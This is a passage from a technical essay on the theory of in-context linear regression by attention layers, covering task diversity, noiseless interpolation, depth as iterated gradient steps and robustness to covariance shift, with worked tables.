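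These results are upper bounds with no matching lower bound, so the order of the rows in the last table suggests which spectrum needs more tasks but doesn't prove it. The analysis also treats Γ as a free matrix, which makes the loss convex. A real attention layer learns Γ as a product of separate matrices, and Wu and colleagues leave that non-convex problem open. Plotting error against task count is a more direct check, and a later section describes how to do it.

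### An exact count for isotropic inputs

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact theory to compare with when the spectrum is flat and s = d. They fit the same kind of layer to n stored prompts at once by ridge regression on the products xᵢrⱼ. They let the dimension d go to infinity with three ratios fixed: prompt length over d, number of distinct tasks over d, and n over d². It takes about d examples to determine a d-dimensional task vector and about d tasks to estimate the covariance of the task distribution, and the layer has about d² parameters to fit.

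When every prompt brings a new task, n is greater than d² and the ridge penalty goes to zero, their formula for the error on new tasks simplifies to

total risk = R · τ/(τ − 1), with τ = n/d²,

where R is the total risk of the best layer, including the label noise. The pretraining error is thus R/(τ − 1). For d = 100, N = 200 and σ² = 1, R is 1.5, and 100,000 prompts leave a pretraining error of 0.17, a tenth of the 1.75 that the bound of Wu and colleagues gives at the large step size.

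As a check on the task counts, the exact formula gives about 460,000 prompts for s = 50 and 1.9 million for s = 100 at a pretraining error of 0.01 and N = 20, eight to nine times fewer than the corollary. The factor log T, about 15 to 17 here, accounts for the gap. The 460,000 for the flat spectrum with s = 50 is also smaller than the corollary's 700,000 for the geometric spectrum. This doesn't show that the flat spectrum is easier, because the geometric figure is loose too, but it does show that ranking spectra by their upper bounds is unreliable. The two methods also differ, since Lu and colleagues solve for Γ using all the data at once and Wu and colleagues use each task only once.

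Without a ridge penalty, the error diverges as n approaches d² from either side. Below d², the layer can fit every pretraining label exactly, including the noise. As n grows, the error on new prompts falls, rises to the peak at d², and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. A ridge penalty flattens the peak. Transformers with softmax attention showed the same peak, at a number of prompts that grew as d^1.66 for attention alone and about d^2.1 with two or three full blocks. Lu and colleagues do not expect double descent to carry over to training in which every example is new. The flat-spectrum bound does rise for T_eff < s², but this does not contradict their expectation, since a smaller step size lowers the bound.

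### Prompts and distinct tasks are separate budgets

In the scheme of Wu and colleagues, each prompt brings a new task, so T counts both. Lu and colleagues separate the two by drawing the task for each of the n prompts from a fixed pool of k task vectors. For very long prompts, with k > d and n > d², the pretraining error becomes

σ² · κ/((κ − 1)(τ − 1)), with κ = k/d.

With d = 100, σ² = 1 and 100,000 prompts, the error is 0.11 for an unlimited supply of tasks and 0.22 for a pool of 200, even though each of the 200 tasks recurs in about 500 prompts. The error rises to 1.22 with a pool of 110. With 100 or fewer tasks, it diverges as prompts get longer, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the missing ridge penalty. Increasing the number of tasks beyond a few times d therefore helps this layer little, whereas the number of prompts it needs scales with d².

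The pool of pretraining tasks can be even smaller if the tasks share a simpler structure. In *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2025) keep the inputs isotropic and draw all task vectors from a subspace of dimension r. The products of input and prior variance then form a flat spectrum with s = r. Their simulations closely match their calculation, which uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics.

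The error changes sharply where the pool size k equals r. When k exceeds r, the layer does as well on new tasks from the subspace as on the pretraining tasks. For noiseless labels, long pretraining prompts and more than d² of them, the error is

(r/M) · (1 + (1 − r/d)/(n/d² − 1)).

In their setup with d = 40, 20 distinct pretraining tasks, 6,400 prompts and M = 160, the error on new tasks is 0.08 at r = 10 and 0.15 at r = 20, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. At r = 40, the error on new tasks is 0.73, while the error on the pretraining tasks stays at 0.15, because the 20 tasks span only 20 of the 40 directions and give the layer no information about the rest. A one-layer softmax model showed the same trend with r but no sharp transition.

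The number of prompts needed doesn't shrink in the same way. The formula still compares n with d², whereas the flat case of Corollary 4.2 compares T_eff with s². The two descriptions have the same Bayes risk but different training problems. With isotropic inputs, all d input directions have full variance, and noise in the prompt gives every coordinate of r some variance, so a least-squares fit must determine all d² entries of Γ.

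Noise from finite prompts is useful. Takanami and colleagues also trained with r replaced by its limit for an infinitely long prompt, and found that the error no longer improved as r/d fell. In this limit the loss does not depend on the columns of Γ outside the task subspace, so those columns keep their random starting values. Finite prompts act as a ridge penalty of order d/N, which removes these values. Starting from Γ = 0, as Wu and colleagues do, should also avoid the problem, since those columns would stay at zero.

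### Task diversity and memorisation in transformers

These counts are for layers that can only apply one fixed Γ. A deep transformer can also memorise its pretraining tasks, and it may then need far more of them. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model on isotropic regression in 8 dimensions, with prompts of up to 16 examples, and varied the number of task vectors in the pretraining pool. They compared the model with ridge regression and with the Bayes-optimal predictor for the pool, which averages the pretraining task vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt.

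Models trained on small pools of tasks behaved like the second predictor and failed on new tasks. Training on more prompts per task moved the model closer to ridge regression if the pool was above a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and further from it if the pool was smaller. The threshold was roughly 2,000 tasks per dimension, or about 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, but widening the embeddings from 128 to 1,024 had no visible effect on it.

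This gives a pool that grows linearly with dimension, as in the exact theory, but the constant is about 2,000 times larger. Part of the difference comes from the amount of training. Raventós and colleagues trained their base model on 128 million prompts, nearly 8,000 for each task at the threshold. In the comparable transformer experiment, Lu and colleagues trained a model in 40 dimensions on 16,000 prompts in total, and the gap between new and old tasks closed with a pool of fewer than 40 tasks.

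Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain why the number of prompts matters so much. They find that kernel regression on the same problem learns in three phases as the data grow. It first learns the mean of the pretraining tasks, then something close to ridge regression, and finally the memorising predictor, at which point its error on new tasks rises again. The middle phase uses only the mean and covariance of the pretraining tasks, while memorising requires their higher-order statistics. A linear-attention layer cannot represent the memorising predictor, so the theory of linear attention leaves out the last phase.

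Turnbull and Simon conclude that how closely the pool resembles a Gaussian matters more than how many tasks it contains. When they removed the higher-order statistics from a pool of fixed size, transformers memorised much later. A few hundred tasks chosen to resemble a Gaussian might therefore work as well as many thousands drawn at random. However, their argument is for isotropic tasks, and a steep spectrum may change how many tasks the pool needs.

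## When the noise is small

The min formula and the comparison between ridge regression and attention both assume that the signal variance ψ²tr(H) is at most on the order of the noise variance σ². Many experiments violate this assumption by using noiseless labels. The min formula then underestimates the error of ridge regression, and the gap between ridge and a single attention layer, which is at most a modest factor under the assumption, can become very large.

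### Unlearned variance acts as noise

In the equation for the excess risk ε, the signal that ridge has not learned adds to the label noise. The threshold that ridge actually faces is therefore

μ* = (σ² + ε)/(ψ²M),

instead of μ_M = σ²/(ψ²M). In the bounds of Tsigler and Bartlett, the corresponding threshold is (σ²/ψ² + Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)/M, where k is the number of directions that ridge learns.

For eigenvalues i⁻² with ψ² = 1, σ² = 0.001 and M = 100, μ_M is 0.00001 and the min formula gives an excess risk of 0.0063. The formula counts all 316 directions with eigenvalues above μ_M as learned, but ridge cannot learn that many from 100 examples. The equation for ε gives 0.025, four times as much. For this spectrum, the min formula is unreliable when σ²/ψ² is below about 2.5/M.

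With no noise at all, the best penalty σ²/ψ² is zero. Ridge regression becomes interpolation: it picks the shortest vector β̂ that fits every label in the prompt exactly. If the prompt has at least as many examples as there are directions with non-zero variance, β̂ predicts perfectly. Otherwise the equation for ε reduces to

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ*) = M, with ε = ψ²Mμ*.

The effective dimension now equals the number of examples, so each example pays for one direction. The three spectra give very different errors:

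- For a flat spectrum with s > M, the excess risk is ψ²(1 − M/s). Ridge learns the fraction M/s of the signal and nothing else.
- For the power law i⁻ᵃ, μ* is of order M⁻ᵃ and the excess risk of order M^(1−a). At a = 2 it is about 2.5ψ²/M. The exponent is a times that of the noisy case, so removing the noise helps a great deal at a = 2 and hardly at all at a = 1.1.
- For the geometric spectrum, μ* is about 2^(−M−1/2), and the excess risk is about ψ²M times that. Twenty examples bring it down to about 0.00001ψ².

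The constant in the geometric case is uncertain. Risk formulas of this kind become exact when many eigenvalues fall into each range of sizes (Zhou, Vardi and colleagues, 2023, *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*), but the geometric spectrum has only one eigenvalue per factor of two.

Tsigler and Bartlett also find that a negative penalty can be best when the signal is strong and the covariance has a few strong directions followed by a long plateau of weak ones. Their result is for a fixed β. When β is drawn from the isotropic prior, the best penalty is σ²/ψ², which is never negative.

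### Interpolating noisy labels

Interpolation is optimal without noise, but a model that has learned to interpolate may later meet noisy prompts. Its excess risk is then the noiseless error plus a cost for fitting the noise:

excess risk = ψ²Mμ* + (E − 1)σ²,

where μ* is still the noiseless threshold and

E = 1/(1 − (1/M) Σᵢ (λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ*))²).

Zhou and colleagues call E the overfitting coefficient. It is the factor by which interpolation multiplies the label noise, and it depends only on the spectrum and M. They use the same risk formula to prove that, for any target function, the total risk of interpolation is at most E times that of the best-tuned ridge regression.

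For a flat spectrum with s > M, every fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ*) equals M/s, so E = s/(s − M). For M > s, interpolation is no longer possible, and the limit of zero penalty is ordinary least squares, with E = M/(M − s). Both expressions diverge at M = s, where the prompt has just enough examples to determine β̂ and small errors in the labels produce large errors in the weakly determined directions. For the power law, E tends to a. For the geometric spectrum, E grows as about 0.69M.

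The table uses σ² = ψ² = 1 and M = 100.

| Spectrum | Noise multiplier E | Excess risk with zero penalty | Excess risk of tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, s = 50 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| Flat, s = 1,000 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| i⁻² | 2.0 | 1.01 | 0.16 |
| 2⁻ⁱ | about 69 | about 68 | 0.065 |

The geometric spectrum is the easiest of the four for tuned ridge and by far the worst for interpolation. In the flat case with s = 1,000, interpolation does little harm, but only because tuned ridge itself barely improves on always predicting zero.

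### Effective ranks

Why does the noise do so much more damage under a geometric spectrum? Interpolation has to put the noise somewhere. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, show that it does little harm when it can spread over many weak directions, and they measure the supply of such directions with two effective ranks of the tail beyond index k:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)/λ_{k+1},  R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)²/(Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²).

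If the tail consists of n equal eigenvalues, both ranks equal n. For a power law, r_k is about k/(a − 1) and R_k is about k(2a − 1)/(a − 1)². At a = 2, these are k and 3k. For the geometric spectrum, the ranks are 2 and 3 at every k, because the first few eigenvalues of any tail hold nearly all its variance.

Whether the tail can act as a ridge penalty depends on the rank r_k. The tail contributes Σ_{i>k} λᵢ/M to the threshold. This contribution is r_k/M times the largest tail eigenvalue, so when r_k is well above M, the threshold lies above every tail eigenvalue, and interpolation shrinks the tail directions almost as a well-chosen ridge penalty would.

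Bartlett and colleagues let k* be the first index at which r_k reaches a constant multiple of M. If k* is a small enough fraction of M, the cost of fitting the noise is, up to constant factors,

σ²(k*/M + M/R_{k*}).

The term k*/M accounts for the usual error of estimating k* strong coefficients. The other term accounts for the error from using the tail directions to fit the noise, and it is small when R_{k*} is much greater than M. If k* is not a small fraction of M, the error due to noise is at least a constant fraction of σ². Their upper bound on the error in the signal is less useful here because it grows with the squared length of β, which is about ψ²d under the isotropic prior. The term ψ²Mμ* replaces it.

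### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by the limit of their total risk as the number of examples goes to infinity. Overfitting is benign if the risk tends to the unavoidable noise σ², tempered if it tends to a higher finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. They find that interpolation is tempered when the spectrum is a power law with decay exponent a, and that the risk then tends to aσ². In simulations with Gaussian features and 1,024 examples, the measured error followed aσ² as a varied. For a fixed target, any fixed positive penalty makes overfitting benign.

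Zhou and colleagues classify interpolation by the ratio k/r_k. For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many non-zero eigenvalues, interpolation is benign if the ratio tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. The ratio tends to a − 1 for the power law, so interpolation is tempered. It is k/2 for the geometric spectrum, so interpolation is catastrophic.

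The eigenvalues of a benign spectrum must have a finite sum yet decay more slowly than any power law with exponent above 1. Bartlett and colleagues show that among spectra of the form i^(−α)·log^(−b)(i + 1), only those with α = 1 and b > 1 are benign. Even with these spectra, the model learns very slowly from the prompt under the isotropic prior. The noiseless error is roughly the variance in the tail, which at b = 2 falls only as 1/log M, so going from 100 examples to a million cuts the error to about a third.

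When the spectrum is flat and s is far above M, whether interpolation is benign depends on the definition. It is benign under the definition of Zhou and colleagues, who compare it with tuned ridge, but not under those of Bartlett and colleagues and Mallinar and colleagues, who compare its error with the noise floor σ², because neither interpolation nor tuned ridge learns much of the signal.

Benign overfitting is easier to obtain in finite dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues find that an exponentially decaying spectrum with an equal amount of variance added in every direction can be benign if the dimension is much larger than M and the added variance is small but not exponentially small. For example, adding a floor of 0.00001 to the geometric spectrum in each of 10,000 directions raises the total variance by 10%. At M = 100, this lowers the noise multiplier from about 69 to 1.10, but it raises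 the noiseless error from practically zero to 0.11 because 100 examples cannot resolve the floor. Measurement error in real inputs could easily produce a floor like this, so an exactly geometric spectrum is probably a worst case that real data seldom reach.

### One attention layer without noise

Removing the noise helps a single attention layer much less than it helps ridge. In the theorem of Wu and colleagues, the best Γ and the lowest risk both depend on c = tr(H) + σ²/ψ², which is still tr(H) when σ² = 0. Even without noise, each direction well above the threshold adds about ψ²tr(H)/M to the risk, because a fixed Γ cannot remove the signal that leaks between directions.

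The next table uses M = N = 20, ψ² = 1 and a total variance of 1, and repeats the σ² = 1 figures from the earlier comparison.

| Spectrum | Ridge, σ² = 1 | Layer, σ² = 1 | Ridge, σ² = 0 | Layer, σ² = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, s = 100 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.608·i⁻² | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.071 | 0.28 |
| Geometric | 0.22 | 0.33 | about 0.00001 | 0.23 |

For the geometric spectrum, the thresholds qᵢ = (1 + λᵢ)/20 fall from 0.075 to 0.05. The first direction contributes 0.5 × 0.075/0.575 = 0.065 to the layer's error, the second 0.050 and the third 0.039, and the contributions from all directions add up to 0.228. Ridge's error is more than ten thousand times smaller, whereas with noise the ratio between the two errors was 1.5.

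The rates change in the same way. Without noise, the layer's error still falls as M^(1/a−1) for the power law and as (log M)/M for the geometric spectrum, while ridge's error falls as M^(1−a) and M·2⁻ᴹ, respectively. The flat spectrum with s far above M is again the exception.

The layer is robust to noise because it does not fit its examples exactly. Suppose it was pretrained on noiseless prompts with the geometric spectrum and then receives 20 examples with σ² = 1. The noise adds (σ²/M) Σ(gᵢλᵢ)², or 0.12, to its excess risk, bringing it to 0.35. This is close to the 0.33 of a layer pretrained on noisy prompts, whereas an interpolating predictor would have an excess risk of about 13.

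### The isotropic case

When all d directions have equal variance, the gap has a simple form. Let α = M/d and measure errors as fractions of the signal variance. For large d, noiseless ridge has an error of max(0, 1 − α). For one layer, take λᵢ = 1/d, so that tr(H) = 1 and qᵢ is close to 1/M. The excess risk is then

d · (1/d)(1/M)/(1/d + 1/M) = d/(M + d) = 1/(1 + α).

At α = 1 ridge recovers β exactly, while the layer still misses half of the signal.

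Bordelon and colleagues print (1 + α)⁻² for the same quantity, but this does not follow from their own formula. Their equation 8 gives the loss of a model with L layers as the smallest value, over the step size g of each layer, of the average of (1 − gλ̂)^(2L), where λ̂ runs over the eigenvalues of XᵀX/M. For large d these eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, the limiting distribution for random Gaussian data, whose mean is 1 and whose mean square is 1 + 1/α. With L = 1 the average is

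1 − 2g + g²(1 + 1/α).

The error is smallest at g = α/(1 + α), where it equals 1/(1 + α), which agrees with the theorem of Wu and colleagues. The printed value is also impossible at α = 0.5, where it is 0.44, below the Bayes-optimal predictor's error of 0.5. The mistake is probably only in the text, because their trained models matched the theory of L gradient steps with the best step size.

### Extra layers as extra gradient steps

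With several layers, a linear transformer can repeat the gradient step. Each layer updates the labels of the examples as well as the prediction for the query, so that the next layer receives the residuals, the parts of the labels that the current estimate does not yet explain. After L layers the error in β is

(I − ΓXᵀX/M)ᴸβ.

This closes the gap to ridge because the leaked signal shrinks with the residuals. After the first step, the strong directions hold much less unexplained signal, so less leaks into the weak ones. The layer still uses a fixed Γ, but repeated multiplication by XᵀX brings in the particular prompt's correlations.

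For isotropic inputs, the formula of Bordelon and colleagues gives the following errors without noise. The best step size is α/(1 + α) at every depth.

| α = M/d | Ridge | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.072 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

At α = 4, each additional layer cuts the error by a factor of two to three. At α = 1, the error falls very slowly. It equals the probability that 2L tosses of a fair coin give exactly L heads, about 1/√(πL), so halving it takes four times as many layers.

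Depth is unnecessary in the limit of very long prompts, as Bordelon and colleagues conclude, because a single layer then reaches zero error. At any finite α, however, a deeper model has a lower error, and its relative advantage grows with α.

The same numbers apply to any spectrum if Γ is a multiple of H⁻¹, because the preconditioner then whitens the inputs and the errors become fractions of ψ²tr(H). This choice of Γ works well when M is well above d, but poorly when the prompt is short and the spectrum decays. With the geometric spectrum in 100 dimensions and 20 examples, it leaves at least 80% of the signal unlearned at any depth, while one layer with the damped Γ leaves 23%.

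### How the eigenvalue ratio sets the number of layers

A gradient step of size g multiplies the error along each principal direction of the prompt's data by 1 − gλ̂, where λ̂ is the eigenvalue for that direction. A step small enough for the largest eigenvalue is too small to reduce the error quickly along the direction with the smallest. If ρ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, the best constant step multiplies the slowest-shrinking error by (ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1) in each layer, so the number of layers needed to reach a given error grows in proportion to ρ.

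This explains the rows of the table. For isotropic inputs at α = 4, the eigenvalues of XᵀX/M lie between 0.25 and 2.25, a ratio of 9, and each layer multiplies the slowest-shrinking error by 0.8. At α = 1 the smallest eigenvalue tends to zero as d grows, so no fixed number of layers can resolve every direction. The eigenvalues of H are all equal, so these ratios come only from the randomness of a finite prompt.

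Better step sizes reduce the number of layers needed. In *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) study noiseless prompts. They prove that a model whose layers update only the labels, not the inputs x, needs at least about √ρ layers to handle every prompt whose eigenvalues differ by at most a factor of ρ. They also construct such a model that reaches relative error δ with about √ρ·ln(1/δ) layers. It uses Chebyshev iteration, which is gradient descent with a different, chosen step size at each step. If the layers can also transform the inputs, the lower bound falls to about log ρ, and a construction by Fu and colleagues based on Newton's method matches it.

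For a noiseless prompt of 20 examples from the geometric spectrum, ρ is on the order of 2²⁰, about a million. Matching ridge would then take around a thousand layers if the model updates only the labels, and perhaps a few dozen if it also transforms the inputs. But few applications need an error of 0.00001, and to bring the error down to about 0.001, a model only has to learn the ten strongest directions, where ρ is about 500 and √ρ about 23. A suitable Γ reduces ρ further, as long as the covariance stays the same from prompt to prompt.

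### Noise limits the useful depth

With noisy labels, more steps are not always better, because the later ones mostly fit noise. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* makes the trade-off explicit for a one-layer model that applies itself t times, each time taking a plain gradient step of size η. For eigenvalues i⁻ᵃ, its bound on the excess risk is, up to constants,

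ψ²(tη)^(1/a−1) + (σ²/M)(tη)^(1/a).

The first term is the signal not yet learned, which falls as the number of steps grows, and the second is the fitted noise, which rises. They are equal when tη = ψ²M/σ², which equals 1/μ_M. Stopping there gives the same rate as tuned ridge, M^(1/a−1), so the number of steps regularizes the fit as the ridge penalty does.

A model therefore needs more steps when the labels are cleaner. With plain gradient steps of a fixed size, dividing σ² by 100 requires 100 times as many steps, until the effective noise comes mainly from the variance in the unlearned tail. A deep model pretrained on noiseless prompts learns something close to interpolation, so noisy test labels probably increase its error through the noise multiplier E. I expect this increase to be largest for steep spectra and for prompts with about as many examples as dimensions. Bordelon and colleagues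 find that the best step size falls as the noise rises, and smaller steps give a model of fixed depth the effect of stopping early.

### Multi-step solvers in recent work

Most of these results describe linear attention, but several 2026 papers find iterative solvers in softmax models. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* shows that K softmax layers approximate K gradient steps when the prompt is long. With a few hundred or more examples, an eight-layer stack with hand-set weights almost exactly matched the result of eight gradient steps. The step size was only 0.01, so this confirms that the layers carry out gradient descent but not that eight of them come close to the best predictor.

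Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, extend the idea to non-linear regression. Richardson iteration, the same scheme as above, repeatedly corrects an estimate by its residual. In their construction, softmax attention supplies the kernel between examples, and the multilayer perceptrons do the arithmetic within each position. Deeper layers of their models correspond to later iterates of the classical solver.

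Trained models do not always learn gradient descent. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, trained an attention-only softmax transformer on noiseless systems with 15 examples in 15 dimensions, the hard case α = 1. They applied random rotations at every layer, which made the learned computation easier to interpret. The model's error fell with depth in a pattern that matched neither gradient descent nor conjugate gradient, a faster classical method.

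The layers mixed the examples with one another, applying the same mixture to inputs and labels. This leaves the solution unchanged but alters the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, whose ratio ρ fell from a median of about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer. A model that updates only the labels cannot alter these eigenvalues, because its inputs never change. Two numbers per layer were enough to reproduce the trained model's predictions with an R² above 0.98. Lutz and colleagues turned the mechanism into a standalone algorithm for linear systems, which improved the eigenvalue ratio on all 31 real-world matrices they tried.

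Lutz and colleagues trained the model without label noise, which matters if such a solver is used for regression. Mixing the examples also mixes the noise in their labels, and the exact solution of the transformed system still interpolates the noisy labels. The noise multiplier for this solution peaks when there are as many examples as dimensions. A model trained on noisy prompts would have to learn to stop short of the exact solution, and Lutz and colleagues did not test whether it would still use the same mechanism.

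## When the covariance differs from the one seen in pretraining

In the results so far, the test inputs have the same covariance H as the pretraining inputs. A single attention layer relies on this because its Γ is a damped inverse of H, whereas ridge regression never uses H.

### Multiplying by the wrong inverse

In a long prompt, Xᵀy/M is close to H′β, where H′ is the covariance of the test inputs. A layer with Γ = H⁻¹ then estimates β as H⁻¹H′β, which is correct only if H′ = H. Bordelon and colleagues give the resulting loss for L layers that share one Γ, with noiseless labels and unlimited prompts in both pretraining and testing. For an isotropic test prior it is

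ψ² tr[ ((I − H⁻¹H′)ᴸ)ᵀ H′ (I − H⁻¹H′)ᴸ ].

If H and H′ have the same principal directions, with eigenvalues λᵢ and λ′ᵢ, this becomes

ψ² Σᵢ λ′ᵢ(1 − λ′ᵢ/λᵢ)^(2L).

If the variance along a direction has doubled since pretraining, the error in that direction is as large as if the model ignored it, and if the variance has more than doubled, the error is larger still. Adding layers reduces the error in directions where the ratio λ′ᵢ/λᵢ is below 2 but increases it where the ratio is above 2.

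With 100 dimensions and ψ² = 1, pretraining one layer on the flat spectrum with s = 100 gives Γ = 100·I. If the layer is then tested on data with the power-law spectrum 0.608·i⁻², the variance of the first direction is 61 times what it was in pretraining, and the layer overestimates that coefficient 61-fold. This direction accounts for about 2,170 of the total loss of 2,200, while always predicting zero would give a loss of 1. With two layers, the loss is about 7.8 million.

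The reverse shift looks even worse. A layer pretrained on the power law and tested on the flat spectrum has a loss of about 5,400, nearly all of it from the directions that had the least variance in pretraining. The 100th direction has 164 times as much variance at test time as it had in pretraining.

A change of units can cause this kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues point out that multiplying every input by k multiplies the layer's predictions by k² relative to the correct ones. Switching the inputs from metres to feet therefore makes the predictions almost 11 times too large. Ordinary least squares is unaffected because it refits to each prompt.

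### Finite pretraining prompts limit some of the damage

The loss above assumes an exact inverse, but pretraining on prompts of N examples gives the damped entries gᵢ = 1/(λᵢ + (c + λᵢ)/N), which never exceed N/c. Repeating the earlier derivation with different test eigenvalues gives the excess risk

ψ² Σᵢ λ′ᵢ(1 − gᵢλ′ᵢ)² + (ψ²/M) Σᵢ gᵢ²λ′ᵢ²(c′ + λ′ᵢ), with c′ = tr(H′) + σ²/ψ².

The table evaluates this for 100 dimensions, M = N = 200 and σ² = ψ² = 1, with the principal directions unchanged.

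| Pretrained on | Tested on flat, s = 100 | Tested on 0.608·i⁻² | Tested on 2⁻ⁱ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, s = 100 | 0.50 | about 540 | about 330 |
| 0.608·i⁻² | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 2⁻ⁱ | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The two kinds of shift now increase the error by very different amounts. The layer pretrained on the power law no longer overshoots on the flat spectrum, because the damping keeps every gᵢλ′ᵢ below 1. It shrinks the strong directions too much, which adds at most their signal variance to the error, and passes on more noise in the weak ones. The layer pretrained on the flat spectrum has gᵢ ≈ 50 in every direction, so on the power law its estimate of the first coefficient is 30 times the true value, and damping cannot prevent this.

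For a long test prompt, fitting a direction does more harm than ignoring it when λ′ᵢ exceeds 2(λᵢ + q_N), where q_N = (c + λᵢ)/N as before. Fitting is therefore harmful in directions that were weak in pretraining and are strong at test time. In the table, a pretraining spectrum that is too steep is safer than one that is too flat only because its strong directions are also the strong directions of the test spectrum.

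The layer can fail when the principal directions change, even if the spectrum stays the same. When it is pretrained on a power law with eigenvalues 0.608·i⁻², its average excess risk is 0.12 on that covariance, but about 1,800 on one with the same eigenvalues and random principal directions. In 100 dimensions a random direction lies mostly along directions that were weak in pretraining, and Γ amplifies those. Bordelon and colleagues gradually rotated the covariance away from its pretraining orientation and found that the loss rose with the angle at every depth they tried.

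As with prompt length, dividing Γ by a single number can remove much of this error. For the flat-trained layer on the power law, dividing by 29 lowers the excess risk from 540 to 0.32, which is still almost three times that of a layer pretrained on the power law. The formula in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* for the equivalent softmax correction also requires the test covariance. The paper also notes that linear attention is more vulnerable to a shift in the mean of the inputs than softmax attention, whose weights sum to one.

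### Varying the covariance in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues find that, with long prompts, one layer tolerates labels from any task vector and a final query x from almost any distribution, as long as the examples keep their pretraining covariance. It does not tolerate a change in that covariance, and they prove that varying the covariance during pretraining does not fix this.

Their theorem covers diagonal covariances whose entries are independent random draws for each prompt. Training by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps) still reaches the best possible weights, and for long prompts these have

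gᵢ = E[λᵢ²]/E[λᵢ³].

Because gᵢ is fixed, it cannot equal 1/λᵢ for every prompt when λᵢ changes from prompt to prompt. If each λᵢ is exponentially distributed with mean 1, then E[λᵢ²] = 2 and E[λᵢ³] = 6, so gᵢ = E[λᵢ²]/E[λᵢ³] = 1/3, and the average prediction is a third of the correct value.

The layer is exact in a direction with variance 3 and shrinks too much in one with variance 1, but low-variance directions contribute less to y. The loss is only E[λᵢ] − E[λᵢ²]²/E[λᵢ³], which is a third of the signal variance in this example. That is far below an error of 540, but unlike the error of ridge regression, it does not go to zero as prompts get longer.

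Deeper non-linear models handle a changed covariance better, but only up to a point. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on noiseless regression in 20 dimensions, some with an identity covariance and some with the random exponential one. Models trained on the identity handled random covariances at the ordinary scale but failed when the test covariance was 4 or 9 times as large. Training on random covariances improved results at the larger scales, but at 9 times the ordinary scale the models still did not match least squares.

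### Randomly rotated covariances

Bordelon and colleagues study a simpler version of the remedy, in which every prompt has the same spectrum but its own random principal directions. Averaging over all rotations treats every direction equally, so the gradient of the loss is a multiple of the identity at Γ = 0 and throughout gradient flow, and training ends at Γ = γI. The model cannot store an inverse covariance and instead runs plain gradient descent on each prompt.

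This costs accuracy even with unlimited prompts. With step size g, one gradient step leaves an error of ψ² Σᵢ λᵢ(1 − gλᵢ)². The best step is g = Σλᵢ²/Σλᵢ³, and the loss is then

ψ² (Σᵢ λᵢ − (Σᵢ λᵢ²)²/Σᵢ λᵢ³).

For the spectrum 0.608·i⁻², the best step size is 1.75. A step of this size recovers the first coefficient almost exactly but only 27% of the second. The next table gives the loss for noiseless prompts of unlimited length when every layer uses the same step size, chosen to be the best.

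| Spectrum (total variance 1) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, any s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.608·i⁻² | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 2⁻ⁱ | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.055 | 0.026 |

One layer is enough for the flat spectrum, even if its s directions change with every prompt, because all its non-zero eigenvalues equal 1/s and a single step of size s is right for all of them. For the decaying spectra, only adding layers lowers the loss. If the covariance is instead fixed across prompts, one layer reaches zero loss in this limit for any spectrum, as it does for isotropic data.

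*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* gives a second reason for depth that applies even when the inputs are isotropic. It fixes the total information a model can pool from its examples, regardless of the number of layers. If the prior on β is Gaussian, the remaining uncertainty does not depend on what the first layers have found, so adapting later measurements to earlier results does not help, and one layer does as well as many. If β is instead a path through a binary tree, early layers can identify the first branches, and later layers can then restrict their measurements to the coordinates below those branches.

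Rotating the covariance during pretraining makes a model robust to new directions, but not to larger inputs. In the eight-layer model for the power law, the product of the best step size and the largest eigenvalue is 1.68, and gradient descent diverges when this product exceeds 2. Test inputs 9% larger than those in pretraining reach that limit. Doubling the scale of the inputs would multiply the squared error in the top direction by about 10¹². Deeper models need larger steps to reduce the error in the weak directions, so they diverge after a smaller increase in input scale.

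### Scale changes and separate layers

According to Gatmiry and colleagues, scale also determines how much depth a model needs. They prove that for any linear-attention model of L layers that updates only the labels, and for any noiseless prompt, multiplying the inputs and labels by some factor between 1 and 36L² makes the prediction off by at least a quarter of the correct value. Their √ρ bound on the number of layers follows from this result. When the covariance varies, ρ is the ratio between the largest eigenvalue in any prompt and the smallest in any other, so prompts on different scales call for more layers even if each prompt is isotropic.

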